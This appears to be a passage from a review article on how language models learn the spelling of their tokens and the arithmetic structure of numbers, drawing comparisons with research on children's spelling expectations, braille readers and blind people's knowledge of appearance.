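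Sato and Sasano ruled out other explanations with an artificial tokenizer. Its vocabulary contained every string of one, two or three letters, with and without a leading space, giving 2 × (26 + 26² + 26³) = 36,556 tokens. They used it to split the random-letter text into tokens and trained nanoGPT on the result. The probe scored 62.4%, even though the text contained no real words and the tokenizer's rules did not come from any language.

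They then replaced every token with a random one of the same length, keeping any leading space. This left the pattern of token lengths and spaces unchanged but removed any connection between a token's letters and its neighbours. Accuracy fell to 50.1%. This control is strong evidence that the merge rules were responsible for the earlier score, because the two training texts differed only in that connection. The model is also unlikely to have memorised separate pairs, since a vocabulary of this size has about 1.3 billion possible pairs.

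The accuracy for each position in a token, again in percent, supports this explanation.

| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that start a word | 49.8 | 54.4 | 90.6 |
| Later tokens | 73.8 | 61.2 | 72.5 |

The artificial tokenizer always begins by joining the leading space to the letter after it. The first letter of a word therefore never affects where the word is split, and the probe detects it no better than chance. The third letter of a token like "␣def" does affect the splits. The token can form only if the "f" has not already joined the letter after it, so the tokens that can follow depend on the "f".

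### Which letters can follow which

Spelling rules give a model further evidence about a word's letters when the word is split into several tokens. In English, "ck" rarely starts a word, and "tch" and "dge" usually follow a short vowel, as in "catch" and "badge". Children use these regularities when they learn to spell, and a model could too, because the letters in one token limit which tokens are likely to come next.

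To study this without merge rules, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer that cuts every word into groups of three letters. "Enterprise" becomes "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The tokenizer places the cuts only by counting letters, so their positions don't depend on which letters are present. The table compares this tokenizer with BPE on ordinary English text, using only tokens of up to three letters.

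| Tokenizer | Tokens that start a word | Later tokens | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three letters | 50.1% | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| BPE | 75.3% | 86.2% | 80.4% |

Sato and Sasano attribute the 30.2-point gap in the first row to spelling rules. They think the earlier tokens in a word limit which letters a later token can contain, while the first token has no such limits. They attribute BPE's 25.2-point advantage on tokens that start a word to merge rules.

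The score of 50.1% is surprisingly low. Spelling rules work in both directions, so if "erp" often follows "␣ent", that is evidence about the letters in both tokens. The tokens that start a word also include complete short words such as "the" and "dog", whose grammar and meaning should help the probe. The probe found no spelling information in these embeddings, but the text could still have contained clues. Later tokens include endings such as "ing" and "ed", so grammar probably contributes to the 80.3%. Spelling rules probably cause much of the gap, but the experiment does not isolate them as cleanly as the artificial tokenizer isolates merge rules.

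### Text that spells words out

A model may also learn spelling from text that identifies some or all of a word's letters, such as "t h e" written with spaces, an explanation of how to spell a name, or a list of words beginning with "z". The model can then connect those letters with the word.

Kaushal and Mahowald's GPT-J results, described in the previous section, suggest that such text was not the main source of the model's spelling knowledge. Alphabetical lists should teach first letters best, and words written out letter by letter should teach common words best, but GPT-J showed little sign of either pattern. However, Itzhak and Levy found that their SpellingBee probe spelled RoBERTa-Large's common tokens more accurately than its rare ones. Kaushal and Mahowald tested for single letters, whereas SpellingBee has to produce a complete spelling, which is easier for common tokens because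 they tend to be shorter.

The experiments with random letters rule out spelled-out text as a source, because scrambling "the" and "t h e" separately destroys the connection between them. The experiments on ordinary English do not, as Sato and Sasano acknowledge, so spelled-out text could account for part of the scores there. None of these studies tested this directly by removing as much spelled-out text as possible from a training text, training a new model on the rest, and comparing its knowledge of spelling with the original model's.

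### Teaching a model to spell first

In the experiment by Itzhak and Levy described in the first section, teaching RoBERTa-Large to spell in advance did not improve its language modelling. If spelling helps a model predict text, starting with this knowledge might have helped it learn faster.

One explanation is that ordinary training teaches the useful parts of spelling very quickly. Sato and Sasano found some support for this when they tested nanoGPT at five points during training. The probe scored 61.4% at the first point and 66.7% at the end, so about two thirds of the final gain over chance had appeared by the first test.

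Another explanation is that a model can predict most text fairly well without knowing the letters in each word, so even a large improvement in spelling might barely change the average penalty. The results of *StochasTok* fit this explanation, because random splitting greatly improved performance on letter questions but left scores on standard language tests about the same.

### Larger models and other languages

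Most of these experiments used small models trained on English. In Sato and Sasano's tests, nanoGPT scored 16.7 points above chance, while GPT-J scored 34 points above. Larger models might learn more from the same clues, or rely more on sources that matter little in small ones, such as rare passages that spell words out. The nanoGPT percentages therefore do not show how much each source contributes in a commercial model.

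The balance may also differ between languages. A language with many word endings offers more grammatical clues, and one with very regular spelling may have stronger rules about which letters can follow which. The effects of merge rules also depend on the writing system. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a tokenizer can join characters from neighbouring words. Xu and colleagues found that between 14% and 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. So evidence from merge rules can extend from one word to the next, which is rare in English.

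Larger models may also store spelling in a different place. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied four models with roughly 7 billion parameters, using tokens of at least five letters. Given three examples, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9%. Probes trained on the embeddings identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in every model except Amber, but did worse on each later letter.

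Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes on the models' internal numbers just before each letter was due. In Llama 3, accuracy rose sharply a little before the middle layer, and in the last layers of most of the models it was nearly perfect. The high scores at the end are expected, since the model is about to write the letter. It is more informative that the models could write more letters correctly than the probes could find in the embeddings. The probes may have missed some information, but Hiraoka and Inui conclude that later layers supply much of the spelling. Sato and Sasano probed only embeddings, so their experiments may miss much of what a larger model learns about letters.

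## How do people learn spellings they have not seen?

Readers often expect a particular spelling before they see a word in print. A child who has heard the word "shelf" and knows how its sounds are usually written can work out the spelling. Psychologists call such an expectation an orthographic skeleton. According to the orthographic skeleton hypothesis, children form these skeletons while they learn a word by ear, so they begin learning to read it before they first see it.

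In older theories, a child's spoken vocabulary helps her read a word only once she sees it in print. Under the self-teaching hypothesis, a child who sees "break" might first sound it out to rhyme with "peak", notice that the result resembles a word she knows, and correct herself. Stuart and Coltheart suggested in 1988 that vocabulary might help before then, but they did not test the idea.

### Teaching children words without print

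The first direct test in children came from Wegener, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Children reading spoken words*. They invented 32 short words as names for "Professor Parsnip's Inventions". A "nesh", for example, was a metal device with two hands that shuffled cards. The participants were 36 Year 4 children in Sydney, aged about ten. Half learned 16 of the words and half learned the other 16, so each word was familiar to some children and new to the rest. Over four 20-minute sessions, the children saw pictures of the inventions and heard their names, but never saw the names written down. By the end, they could name an average of 10.7 of their 16 inventions.

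One to four days later, the children silently read sentences containing all 32 words while a camera tracked their eye movements. Half the words had predictable spellings, such as "nesh", and half had unpredictable ones, such as "koyb" for the spoken word "coib". When five adults and five children wrote the words from dictation in a pilot test, all ten spelled the predictable words as the researchers did, and none produced any of the unpredictable spellings. Although "koyb" is hard to predict from its sound, a reader could still sound it out correctly because each of its letters has a common pronunciation.

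### Why the interaction matters

Unpredictable spellings such as "koyb" used rarer letter combinations than predictable ones such as "nesh", and Wegener and colleagues could not match the two sets for length. These differences might slow any reader down, so children might look longer at "koyb" than at "nesh" even if they had not expected "coib". Shorter looks at trained words would not show that children expected particular spellings either, since familiar words might just be easier to read.

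The evidence comes from the way the two effects combine. Children can have expectations only about words they have heard, so an unpredictable spelling should cause more extra delay for trained words than for untrained ones. The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences in reading time:

(trained unpredictable − trained predictable) − (untrained unpredictable − untrained predictable)

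Suppose children look at untrained words for 400 milliseconds when the spelling is predictable and 500 when it is not. If training cuts the first time to 320 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap grows from 100 to 180 milliseconds, and the interaction is the increase of 80 milliseconds. A difficulty that adds the same delay to trained and untrained words cancels out. Wegener and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the times, so in their results a delay cancels out if it is the same percentage for both.

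The interaction between training and spelling predictability appeared in the length of the first look at a word, the time spent on it before the eyes moved on, and the total time including any rereading. Training shortened the time children spent on predictable spellings but had no detectable effect on unpredictable ones. Untrained words also took longer to read when their spellings were unpredictable, but the gap was smaller than for trained words.

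The children may instead have formed no expectations in advance. They may have sounded out each word when they saw it and then recognised it from training, which would be easier with common letter patterns. Wegener and colleagues reply that training should then have helped at least a little with "koyb" too, because the children knew the word and could sound it out. This is reasonable, but failing to detect a benefit does not prove that there was none.

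Stronger readers tended to show a larger effect, as the hypothesis predicts, since forming a skeleton requires knowing how sounds map to letters. This evidence is weaker because only one correlation, between the ability to read made-up words and the effect on the first look, remained significant after correction for the number tested.

### Correcting a wrong expectation

Readers need to be able to revise the spellings they expect. In *Tracking the evolution of orthographic expectancies over building visual experience*, Wegener, Wang and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 38 other Year 4 children, who read each word in three different sentences. The interaction appeared at the first and second readings, in both the time before the eyes moved on and the total reading time. By the third reading it was no longer significant, which suggests that the children had begun to replace "coib"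 with "koyb".

Total reading times support this account better than the time before the eyes moved on does. The interaction shrank significantly between the second and third readings in total reading times, but the change was not itself significant in the other measure. The length of the first look, which showed the effect in 2018, did not show it clearly this time.

Two to six days later, the children saw the words one at a time, mixed with new ones, and pressed a button when they recognised a word from the sentences. They recognised trained words more accurately and quickly than untrained ones. Accuracy did not detectably differ between words with predictable and unpredictable spellings, so a wrong first guess does not seem to have done lasting harm.

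### Finding a stem inside a longer word

Children can also form expectations about how parts of words are spelled. In *Acquisition of orthographic forms via spoken complex word training*, Beyersmann, Wegener and colleagues (2022) taught 53 children in Grades 3 to 5 about inventions that "vib", such as a machine for drying hats. The children heard "vibbing", "vibbed" and "vibs", but never "vib" alone. They then read "vib" in a sentence. To expect a particular spelling, they had to separate the stem from its endings and turn its sounds into letters.

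The interaction appeared again in how long readers looked at a word before their eyes moved on and in the total reading time, but not in the duration of the first look. Among untrained words, the predictability of the spelling made no significant difference, so the harder letter patterns that complicated the 2018 study explain little of this result.

When the children then read the same stems aloud, the interaction reversed, and unpredictable spellings slowed them less for trained words than for untrained ones. Beyersmann and colleagues suggest that the children had already corrected their expectations after seeing each word once. That explanation does not fit easily with the 2020 study, in which the expectations still affected the second reading. The tasks differed, though, and reading aloud may depend more on knowing how a word sounds, which would help most when the spelling is unusual.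 The reversal was also only just significant (p = 0.046, where p is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect).

### Words with two possible spellings

The English experiments do not show what spelling, if any, children expect when they hear "coib". They might expect a particular wrong spelling, or they might form expectations only for words with an obvious spelling. In either case, training might not help with "koyb".

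Spanish allows a cleaner test because most of its sounds have only one spelling and a few have two. The made-up word "dalu" can be written only one way, but a word that sounds like "bamu" could begin with b or v. Jevtović, Antzaka and Martin (2022), in *Gepo with a G, or Jepo with a J*, first asked 48 Spanish-speaking adults to spell all the made-up words in the experiment. Two weeks later, each person learned half of the words by ear, as names for unfamiliar objects. The participants then read both the trained and the untrained words in sentences, pressing a key to bring up each word. Half of the words with two possible spellings appeared in the spelling the participant had chosen, and half in the other.

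Participants took longer to read trained words in the spellings they had not chosen than trained words with only one possible spelling. Their chosen spellings caused no such delay, and none of these differences appeared for untrained words. The participants therefore seem to have settled on one spelling while learning each word, even when another was possible. Memory of writing the words two weeks earlier probably does not explain the delay, because participants had written the untrained words then too.

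*Learning spoken words with multiple possible spellings*, a thesis chapter based on the same experiment, also ran the analysis with spellings sorted by how common their opening letters are in Spanish instead of by each person's own choice. The interaction was then no longer significant, which suggests that readers follow their own habits more than the statistics of the language. However, the estimated effect fell only from 0.069 to 0.043 on the logarithmic scale, so the experiment cannot clearly separate the two explanations.

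Jevtović, Antzaka and Martin repeated the test with 46 French-speaking adults in *Déjà-lu* (2023). French has many more sounds with several spellings, so a guessed spelling is more likely to be wrong. The participants still took longer to read trained words in the spelling they had not chosen, such as "jévabe" for someone who had written "gévabe". But training affected reading times differently in the two languages, as the table shows.

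| Spelling shown | Effect of training in Spanish | Effect of training in French |
|---|---|---|
| The only likely spelling | No significant change | Faster reading |
| The participant's choice | No significant change | Faster, but not quite significant |
| The other possible spelling | Slower reading | No significant change |

The slower reading in Spanish is evidence against the idea that training only helps people sound words out. That help might be small for an unexpected spelling, but it should not make people read more slowly than they would have without training. A mismatch with the spelling they expected could slow them down. The result is only modestly strong (p = 0.042), and the Spanish participants read trained words slightly more slowly than untrained ones overall, averaging 432 milliseconds against 419.

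Jevtović and colleagues suggest that Spanish readers are used to guessing correctly, so a wrong guess slows them down, while French and English readers are used to guessing wrongly and benefit when they are right. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test the difference between the languages directly. The main interaction was only just significant in both studies (p = 0.043 in Spanish and 0.046 in French), though the pattern they share is more convincing than either result alone.

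### Do people do this automatically?

The participants in all these experiments knew they were supposed to learn words, so they might have imagined spellings on purpose to help them remember. In the French study, people who showed a larger spelling effect remembered the words better, mainly if they also had good short-term memory for sounds. Bryant, Duff and colleagues found in *Invisible Print* that reading skill predicts how well children learn new spoken words taught without print. Both findings fit a deliberate strategy, but they also fit an automatic process that happens to help memory.

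Another chapter of Jevtović's thesis, *The nature of orthographic effects in spoken word learning*, reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Sixty-four Spanish speakers heard the same words paired with the same pictures. About half knew they had to learn the words, while the others believed the task tested how well they recognised objects in different sizes and colours. Both groups later matched words to pictures about equally well, with 64% and 63% correct, compared with 25% for guessing.

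The people who had not known they were learning words read all the spellings at similar speeds, so they showed no sign of expecting particular spellings. Those who had been learning deliberately took longer to read trained words in the spelling they had not chosen. But the key interaction between training and spelling was not significant in either group, and the spelling effect did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment therefore failed to reproduce the earlier Spanish result under the conditions where it should have appeared. A calculation in the chapter suggests that a study would need at least 96 deliberate learners to have a 70% chance of detecting the interaction, about three times as many as this one had.

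*To spell or not to spell*, a conference abstract by Jevtović, Kapnoula and Martin, concludes that people form spelling expectations as a strategy, not automatically. The thesis draws a more cautious conclusion, which is justified given the data. Beyersmann and colleagues consider an automatic process more likely, but they did not test this either.

### Contracted braille

Braille readers face a problem more like a language model's, because one sign can stand for several letters. Braille is written in cells, small groups of raised dots that people read with their fingertips. In uncontracted braille, each letter has its own cell. Contracted braille, the usual form in English books, saves space with about 180 abbreviations. One cell stands for "sh" and another for "ed", so "shed" takes two cells. The letter k on its own means "knowledge", p means "people", and "rcv" means "receive".

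Like a token, a braille contraction gives the reader one unit in place of several letters. The cell for "sh" does not contain the cells for s and h, just as a token's ID does not contain its letters. But a teacher can explain what the cell stands for. A braille reader who has learned the contractions therefore has something like the tokenizer's vocabulary list, which a model never receives.

Even so, knowing that k means "knowledge" gives a reader the word's sound and meaning but not its full spelling, because the sound does not reveal the silent k or the d before the g. Readers can learn the hidden spelling of some words from related forms. The one-letter braille signs for "people" and "like" apply only when the word stands alone, so "peoples" and "likely" appear with all their letters. A model might similarly connect the different tokens of "dictionary" and "dictionaries". Braille readers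 can also learn spellings from lessons, uncontracted text and typing on an ordinary keyboard, all of which present the letters directly.

Braille contractions also follow the structure of words more closely than tokens do. A braille writer does not use the sign for "th" in "pothole", because the t and the h belong to different parts of the word. Byte-pair encoding has no such rule, since it merges characters only by frequency.

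Some teachers start children on uncontracted braille, partly so that they read every letter of each word. Wall Emerson, Holbrook and D'Andrea (2009) followed young braille readers for several years in the ABC Braille Study and found that those who learned more contractions early tended to do better on literacy measures. This makes it less likely that contractions seriously hold children back. But the researchers did not assign children to a method at random, and teachers may have introduced contractions sooner to children who were already doing well.

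*Orthographic units in the absence of visual processing* (Fischer-Baum and Englebretson, 2016) found that experienced adult braille readers seem to process a contraction made of several cells as a single unit, and also recognise meaningful parts of words. This resembles how language models rebuild words from separate letters, but it does not explain how readers learn the letters that a sign such as k for "knowledge" stands for.

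### Knowing what animals look like without seeing them

Blind people's knowledge of appearance is a different comparison, because teaching cannot give them the visual experience they lack. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people. The participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

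Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people infer an animal's appearance largely from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are mammals can infer that they have fur, and someone who knows that they fly may think of them as shaped like birds. If blind people had instead learned about appearance from descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have known most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. Colour was the easiest to describe, but blind and sighted people disagreed about it most.

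Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) proposed in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that people could also learn a good deal about how things look from patterns of word use, even if nobody described their appearance directly. In word embeddings learned from large bodies of text, the similarities between animal names correlated with people's judgements of how similar the animals look, including the judgements of blind participants.

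Kim, Elli and Bedny replied that learning about appearance from language requires inference in either case. Inference from an animal's category and inference from word statistics are hard to separate because they usually make the same predictions. The words "lion" and "tiger" appear in similar contexts partly because lions and tigers are similar kinds of animal, so word statistics already contain much of the information in the categories. The correlation shows that language contains the clues, but not that blind people learn from them. A better test would use animals whose category and usual surrounding words suggest different appearances.

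### How similar are people and models?

A ten-year-old learning the word "nesh" already knows the alphabet, has had several years of reading lessons and can hear the sounds in the word, so she only has to choose among a few likely letters for each sound. A language model starts with random embeddings and receives neither letters nor sounds. The experiments with children therefore show that someone who already knows how letters represent sounds can apply that knowledge to new words, but not that a model could learn to spell.

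Models do get some indirect evidence about sound from the choice between "a" and "an", and perhaps also from rhyming poems and misspellings based on pronunciation. But most of the clues described in the previous section, such as grammar and merge rules, have no close equivalent in these experiments. Models and children can both use orthographic constraints, the regularities in which letters can follow which, although children can learn them from letters they see.

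A model combined with a probe may be the closest parallel to a child with an orthographic skeleton. Itzhak and Levy's SpellingBee probe was trained on thousands of correct spellings before it was tested on new tokens. This training resembles reading lessons because it teaches the probe how patterns in an embedding correspond to letters. The embedding is like the spoken word, which carries information about the spelling without containing letters. A model that spells a word in its own output has no trained probe to help it, so it must have learned the correspondence itself, presumably from text in which some letters appear as separate tokens.

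People and models also differ in how much experience they need and how they correct mistakes. The children in the 2018 study formed their expectations after about 80 minutes of teaching, and those in the 2020 study seem to have begun correcting theirs after reading a word twice. A model trains on trillions of tokens, most of which don't reveal the letters it has inferred. Training can correct a wrong inference only when it makes the model worse at predicting the next token, which may happen rarely.

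Blind people's knowledge of appearance is closer to the model's situation, since much of their evidence has to come from language, though they can also use other senses, such as by touching a cat, and ask questions. Inferring that a bat has fur because it is a mammal resembles inferring that a word contains a "y" because it is an adverb. Both inferences should fail predictably on exceptions. Kim, Elli and Bedny used patterns of disagreement to work out how blind people reached their answers. Researchers could study models in a similar way by checking whether probes wrongly detect a "y" in adverbs such as "often" and "soon".

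## How do models work out the arithmetic structure of numbers?

The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 models gives each whole number from 0 to 999 a single token. The tokens for 17, 27 and 137 have unrelated IDs, so the model's input does not show that all three end in 7. Even so, a probe trained on the embeddings of the 8-billion-parameter version can identify the last digit of numbers it did not see in training almost perfectly.

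The last digit is a residue, the remainder after dividing one number by another. Dividing 137 by 10 leaves 7, written as 137 mod 10 = 7. Even numbers leave 0 when divided by 2, and odd numbers leave 1. Residues repeat at regular intervals as numbers increase, so researchers look for patterns in the embeddings that repeat at the same intervals.

### Repeating patterns in embeddings

Suppose one value in a number's embedding is 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd number. As the numbers count up, this value repeats with a period of 2. A value that tracks the last digit would have a period of 10.

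A Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. If e(n) is the embedding of the number n, and there are N numbers in total, the transform at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

The exponential is a wave that completes one cycle every 1/ν numbers. The terms add up if the embeddings rise and fall in step with the wave, and mostly cancel otherwise. The Fourier power is the squared length of F(ν). For the four values 1, −1, 1, −1, the wave with period 2 is also 1, −1, 1, −1, so the products of the values and the wave add up to 4. Dividing by √4 gives 2, so the power is 4. At a period of 4, the terms cancel and the power is 0.

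A pattern that repeats every 10 numbers may not be a smooth wave, so it can have power at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 9/10. The total power for period 10 is the sum of the power at these nine frequencies.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. GloVe's embeddings had them too, and so did a simple count of how often each number appeared in the training text, so a peak can appear without any learning. The count probably has these peaks because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than the numbers next to them.

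### Why a peak is not enough

To see what a peak measures, we can sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit and average the embeddings in each group. Fu and colleagues prove that the total power for period 10, divided by N, is the average squared distance between these ten averages and the overall average. Power therefore measures how far apart the group averages are, but not how widely the numbers within each group are scattered.

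They use this to prove a two-part theorem. The first part is that if the total power for a period is zero, no linear probe can identify the residue better than guessing. A linear probe scores each possible answer by adding up weighted embedding values.

This part is slightly too strong as stated. Zero power means that all the groups have the same average, which prevents logistic regression, the probe they mainly used, from telling the groups apart, but some other linear rules can still do better than chance. Suppose the numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but the rule "negative means even" is still right for four of the six numbers.

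The second part is that the power can be as large as you like while every linear probe's accuracy stays arbitrarily close to guessing. The proof assigns each number n a single value, e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋, where T is the period and ⌊n/T⌋ is n divided by T, rounded down. A sets the distance between the residue groups, and B sets how quickly the values grow with n. The table shows an example with T = 2 and A = 1.

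| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

In both rows, the average for odd numbers is 1 higher than the average for even numbers, so the power at period 2 is the same, 2.5. In the first row, a single cut at 0.5 separates even from odd numbers. In the second, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so no single cut classifies more than six of the ten correctly. With 1,000 numbers instead of ten, the best single cut would classify 50.1% correctly.

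The same thing happens in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained several models with up to about 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and another was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They scored probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The Transformer's probes scored 96 for even or odd and 85 for the last digit, meaning they got the last digit right about 87% of the time. The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the Transformer, but its probes did no better than guessing.

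The difference lay in the scatter within each group. Fu and colleagues grouped numbers by last digit and looked for the direction in each model's embeddings with the highest ratio of separation between groups to scatter within them. This ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM. The LSTM's peaks also closely resembled those in the raw number counts, so its embeddings may have recorded little more than how common each number was. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, the LSTM's scores rose to 85 for even or odd and 39 for the last digit.

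Like SpellingBee, a linear probe may miss information that is present. The Transformer scored only 63.5 for a number's remainder after division by 5, which corresponds to about 71% correct. But the last digit determines that remainder, so calculating it from the last-digit probe's output would give the right answer at least 87% of the time.

### Which clues in the text matter

Fu and colleagues then changed the Transformer's training data to find out where it learned last digits. The scores use the same scale from 0 to 100.

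| Change to the training data | What it removes | Last-digit score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens per stretch of text | Some links between numbers | 77.2 |
| One number token per stretch of text | All links between numbers | 45.0 |
| Contexts of 64 tokens | Links to distant text | 72.0 |
| Contexts of two tokens | Everything except one neighbour | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | Links between numbers and the words around them | 28.8 |
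| Every number redrawn at random | Everything except how common each number is | About 0 |

The Fourier peaks remained after every change, even the last one, which left the numbers with no connection to the text or to each other. The peaks can therefore arise just from how common each number is, but the model needed other clues to learn last digits.

The words around a number seem to be an important source of information about its arithmetic structure. Replacing the numbers in a text with a run of numbers from other documents kept the sequences realistic but put them next to the wrong words, and the score fell by more than 56 points. One possible clue is that 21, 31 and 41 all take "st" as ordinals, as in "21st". Other numbers help too, perhaps through lists such as 10, 20, 30.

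The experiment does not completely separate these sources. To keep numbers apart, Fu and colleagues blocked attention between stretches of text, which also shortened the context around each number. Short contexts also remove most of the other numbers. Allowing only one number token per stretch separates the parts of longer numbers too, such as 2026, which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into 202 and 6. Some of the loss may therefore come from splitting single numbers.

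In the Transformer trained on unchanged text, scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed close to the level of guessing. Everyday text contains fewer clues to these remainders because people write numbers in base 10, and 10 shares no factor with 3, 7 or 9. Larger models can still learn them. DeepSeek-V3 scored 98.8 for division by 3, 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9, while Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 99.8 for 3 but no better than guessing for 7.

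### Learning residues from addition

A model can also learn residues from addition problems alone, but only if the numbers are long enough to need several tokens. In 482,615 + 731,904, with three digits per token, the right-hand tokens add up to 1,519, so the answer's last token is 519 and 1 carries over. The left-hand tokens and the carry give 482 + 731 + 1 = 1,214, so the token before it is 214 and another 1 carries over. The full answer is 1,214,519.

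In each position, the model has to find a sum mod 1,000. These sums wrap around, so they fit naturally on a circle where 999 is next to 0. Patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit evenly around the circle because all three numbers divide 1,000.

If two numbers and their sum are all below 1,000, each takes a single token, and the sum never wraps around to zero as it can in modular arithmetic. A model could then add by representing the numbers as points along a line, or by memorising the roughly 500,000 possible problems. The task gives a model no more reason to use remainders after division by 10 than remainders after division by any other number.

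Fu and colleagues found this difference when they trained Transformers from scratch on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with both training methods. With single-token numbers, the probes stayed close to chance and the Fourier peaks varied from run to run. In another test on the same six-digit problems, the model learned the remainders when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when a different tokenizer made most numbers single tokens.

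Fu and colleagues also tried other number bases. In base 15, the model learned the remainders for 3, 5 and 15, as expected. In base 16, it learned none. They suggest that this is because addition mod 10 splits into two independent smaller problems, mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 splits into mod 3 and mod 5, while addition mod 16 does not split this way because 16 is a power of 2. This may be right, but sums wrap around in base 16 too, so wrapping around alone is not enough to produce readable remainders.

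### Combining rough size with exact residues

Residues are useful for addition because they can correct a rough estimate. If a model estimates that 15 + 93 is between 104 and 113, and computes that the last digit is 8, only 108 is possible.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After extra training on additions of numbers up to 260, the model got 99.7% of new problems right. It represented the rough size of the answer with slow waves, which had periods longer than about 10, and the answer's residues with faster waves.

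They removed each kind of wave from the outputs of the model's attention layers and its MLPs, the layers that process each position separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that remained.

| Removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

When the slow waves were removed from the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When the fast waves were removed from the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. Fu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later listed this study among those in which researchers had inferred too much from Fourier peaks. But their warning applies only to evidence from the peaks alone, and removing the waves directly tests whether the model uses them.

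Zhou and colleagues also found that embeddings learned from ordinary text make addition much easier to learn. A small GPT-2 trained only on addition reached 54.0% accuracy. With number embeddings copied from the standard GPT-2 and everything else starting from random values, it reached 100%. Those embeddings also contain information about size, so the residues may not fully explain the improvement.

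### Adding by turning dials

A model can add residues simply by placing them on a circle. On a dial marked from 0 to 9, 15 falls at 5 and 93 falls at 3. Turning the dial 5 steps from 0 and then 3 more gives 8, the last digit of 15 + 93 = 108. If x and y are the angles of the two turns, the model needs the cosine and sine of x + y, which it could compute using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

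In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence of this method in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They described each number from 0 to 99 by its position along a line and on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together, the line and circles form a generalised helix, or spiral.

To test whether GPT-J used the helix, researchers gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal values for that number with values calculated from the helix for the right one. This raised the model's score for the correct answer, before conversion to a probability, by 7.2 points. Copying in all the real internal values for the right number raised it by 8.3, so the helix, a short mathematical description, captured most of what the model used. A general-purpose summary with as many dimensions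 as the helix raised the score by 6.1, and a polynomial curve raised it by 3.1.

In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly brings the two numbers to the position where the answer will appear. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact step that combines the two helices, so the use of trigonometric identities remains a hypothesis. The helix fitted Llama 3.1's answers less well. It also did worse than the general-purpose summary for division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so models may represent numbers in other ways for those tasks.

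### One circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) noticed that models often get one digit of a sum wrong and the rest right. When the correct answer is 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last. If the model stored only each number's approximate size, most errors should be close to the right answer.

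Researchers trained a separate probe for each digit to find its position on a circle, like those others have found for the months of the year. For numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit correctly about 91% of the time in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral, another open model. A probe trained to find the whole number on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The result is more surprising for Llama 3, because Mistral's tokenizer already separates the digits.

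To test whether Llama 3 used these circles, Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle while the model completed sums such as "375 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact expected answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random number, and about half of its answers came close. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also stores the number in other ways or had already passed it to later positions.

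### How the grouping of digits causes errors

Models also have to line up the digits of long numbers, and the tokenizer can make this harder. People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 groups them from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0.

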